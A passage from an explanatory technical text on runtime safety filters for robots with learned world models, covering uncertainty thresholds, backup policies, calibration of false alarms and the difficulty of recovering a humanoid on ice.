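and otherwise switches to a backup policy. Here p_fail is the predicted probability that the robot will reach a dangerous state from which the backup cannot save it, and u is an uncertainty estimate. The limit κ makes the filter treat an unreliable prediction as a danger in itself, even if the predicted images look harmless.

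The filter differs from a training penalty because it keeps using the uncertainty estimate after deployment, and a high reward cannot override its limits. Zhang and colleagues point out that earlier methods of enforcing safety with learned models, many based on Gaussian processes, generally relied on strict assumptions such as linear dynamics. A filter with a latent world model can handle images and complicated movements, but the networks that produce its probabilities can be wrong in the same places as the policy's own model.

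On the icy floor, both conditions would hold just before the slip and the filter would allow the step, so it also needs the comparison with real observations. Hansen and Wang think their three signals can detect errors at runtime, and a filter could use them as u, but their experiments compared the signals with video errors, not accidents.

Setting κ involves the same trade-off as setting λ. Conformal calibration could limit false alarms to, say, 1% of safe steps as long as conditions match the calibration data. At that rate, a robot making 50 decisions per second would switch to its backup about once every two seconds if false alarms were spread evenly.

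The backup must also be safe in the state where it takes over. Standing still is usually safe for a four-legged robot on level ground, but a humanoid cannot simply stop mid-stride, and braking hard on ice may cause a fall. The filter therefore has to intervene while the backup can still recover, which requires a model that accurately predicts both the danger and the recovery.
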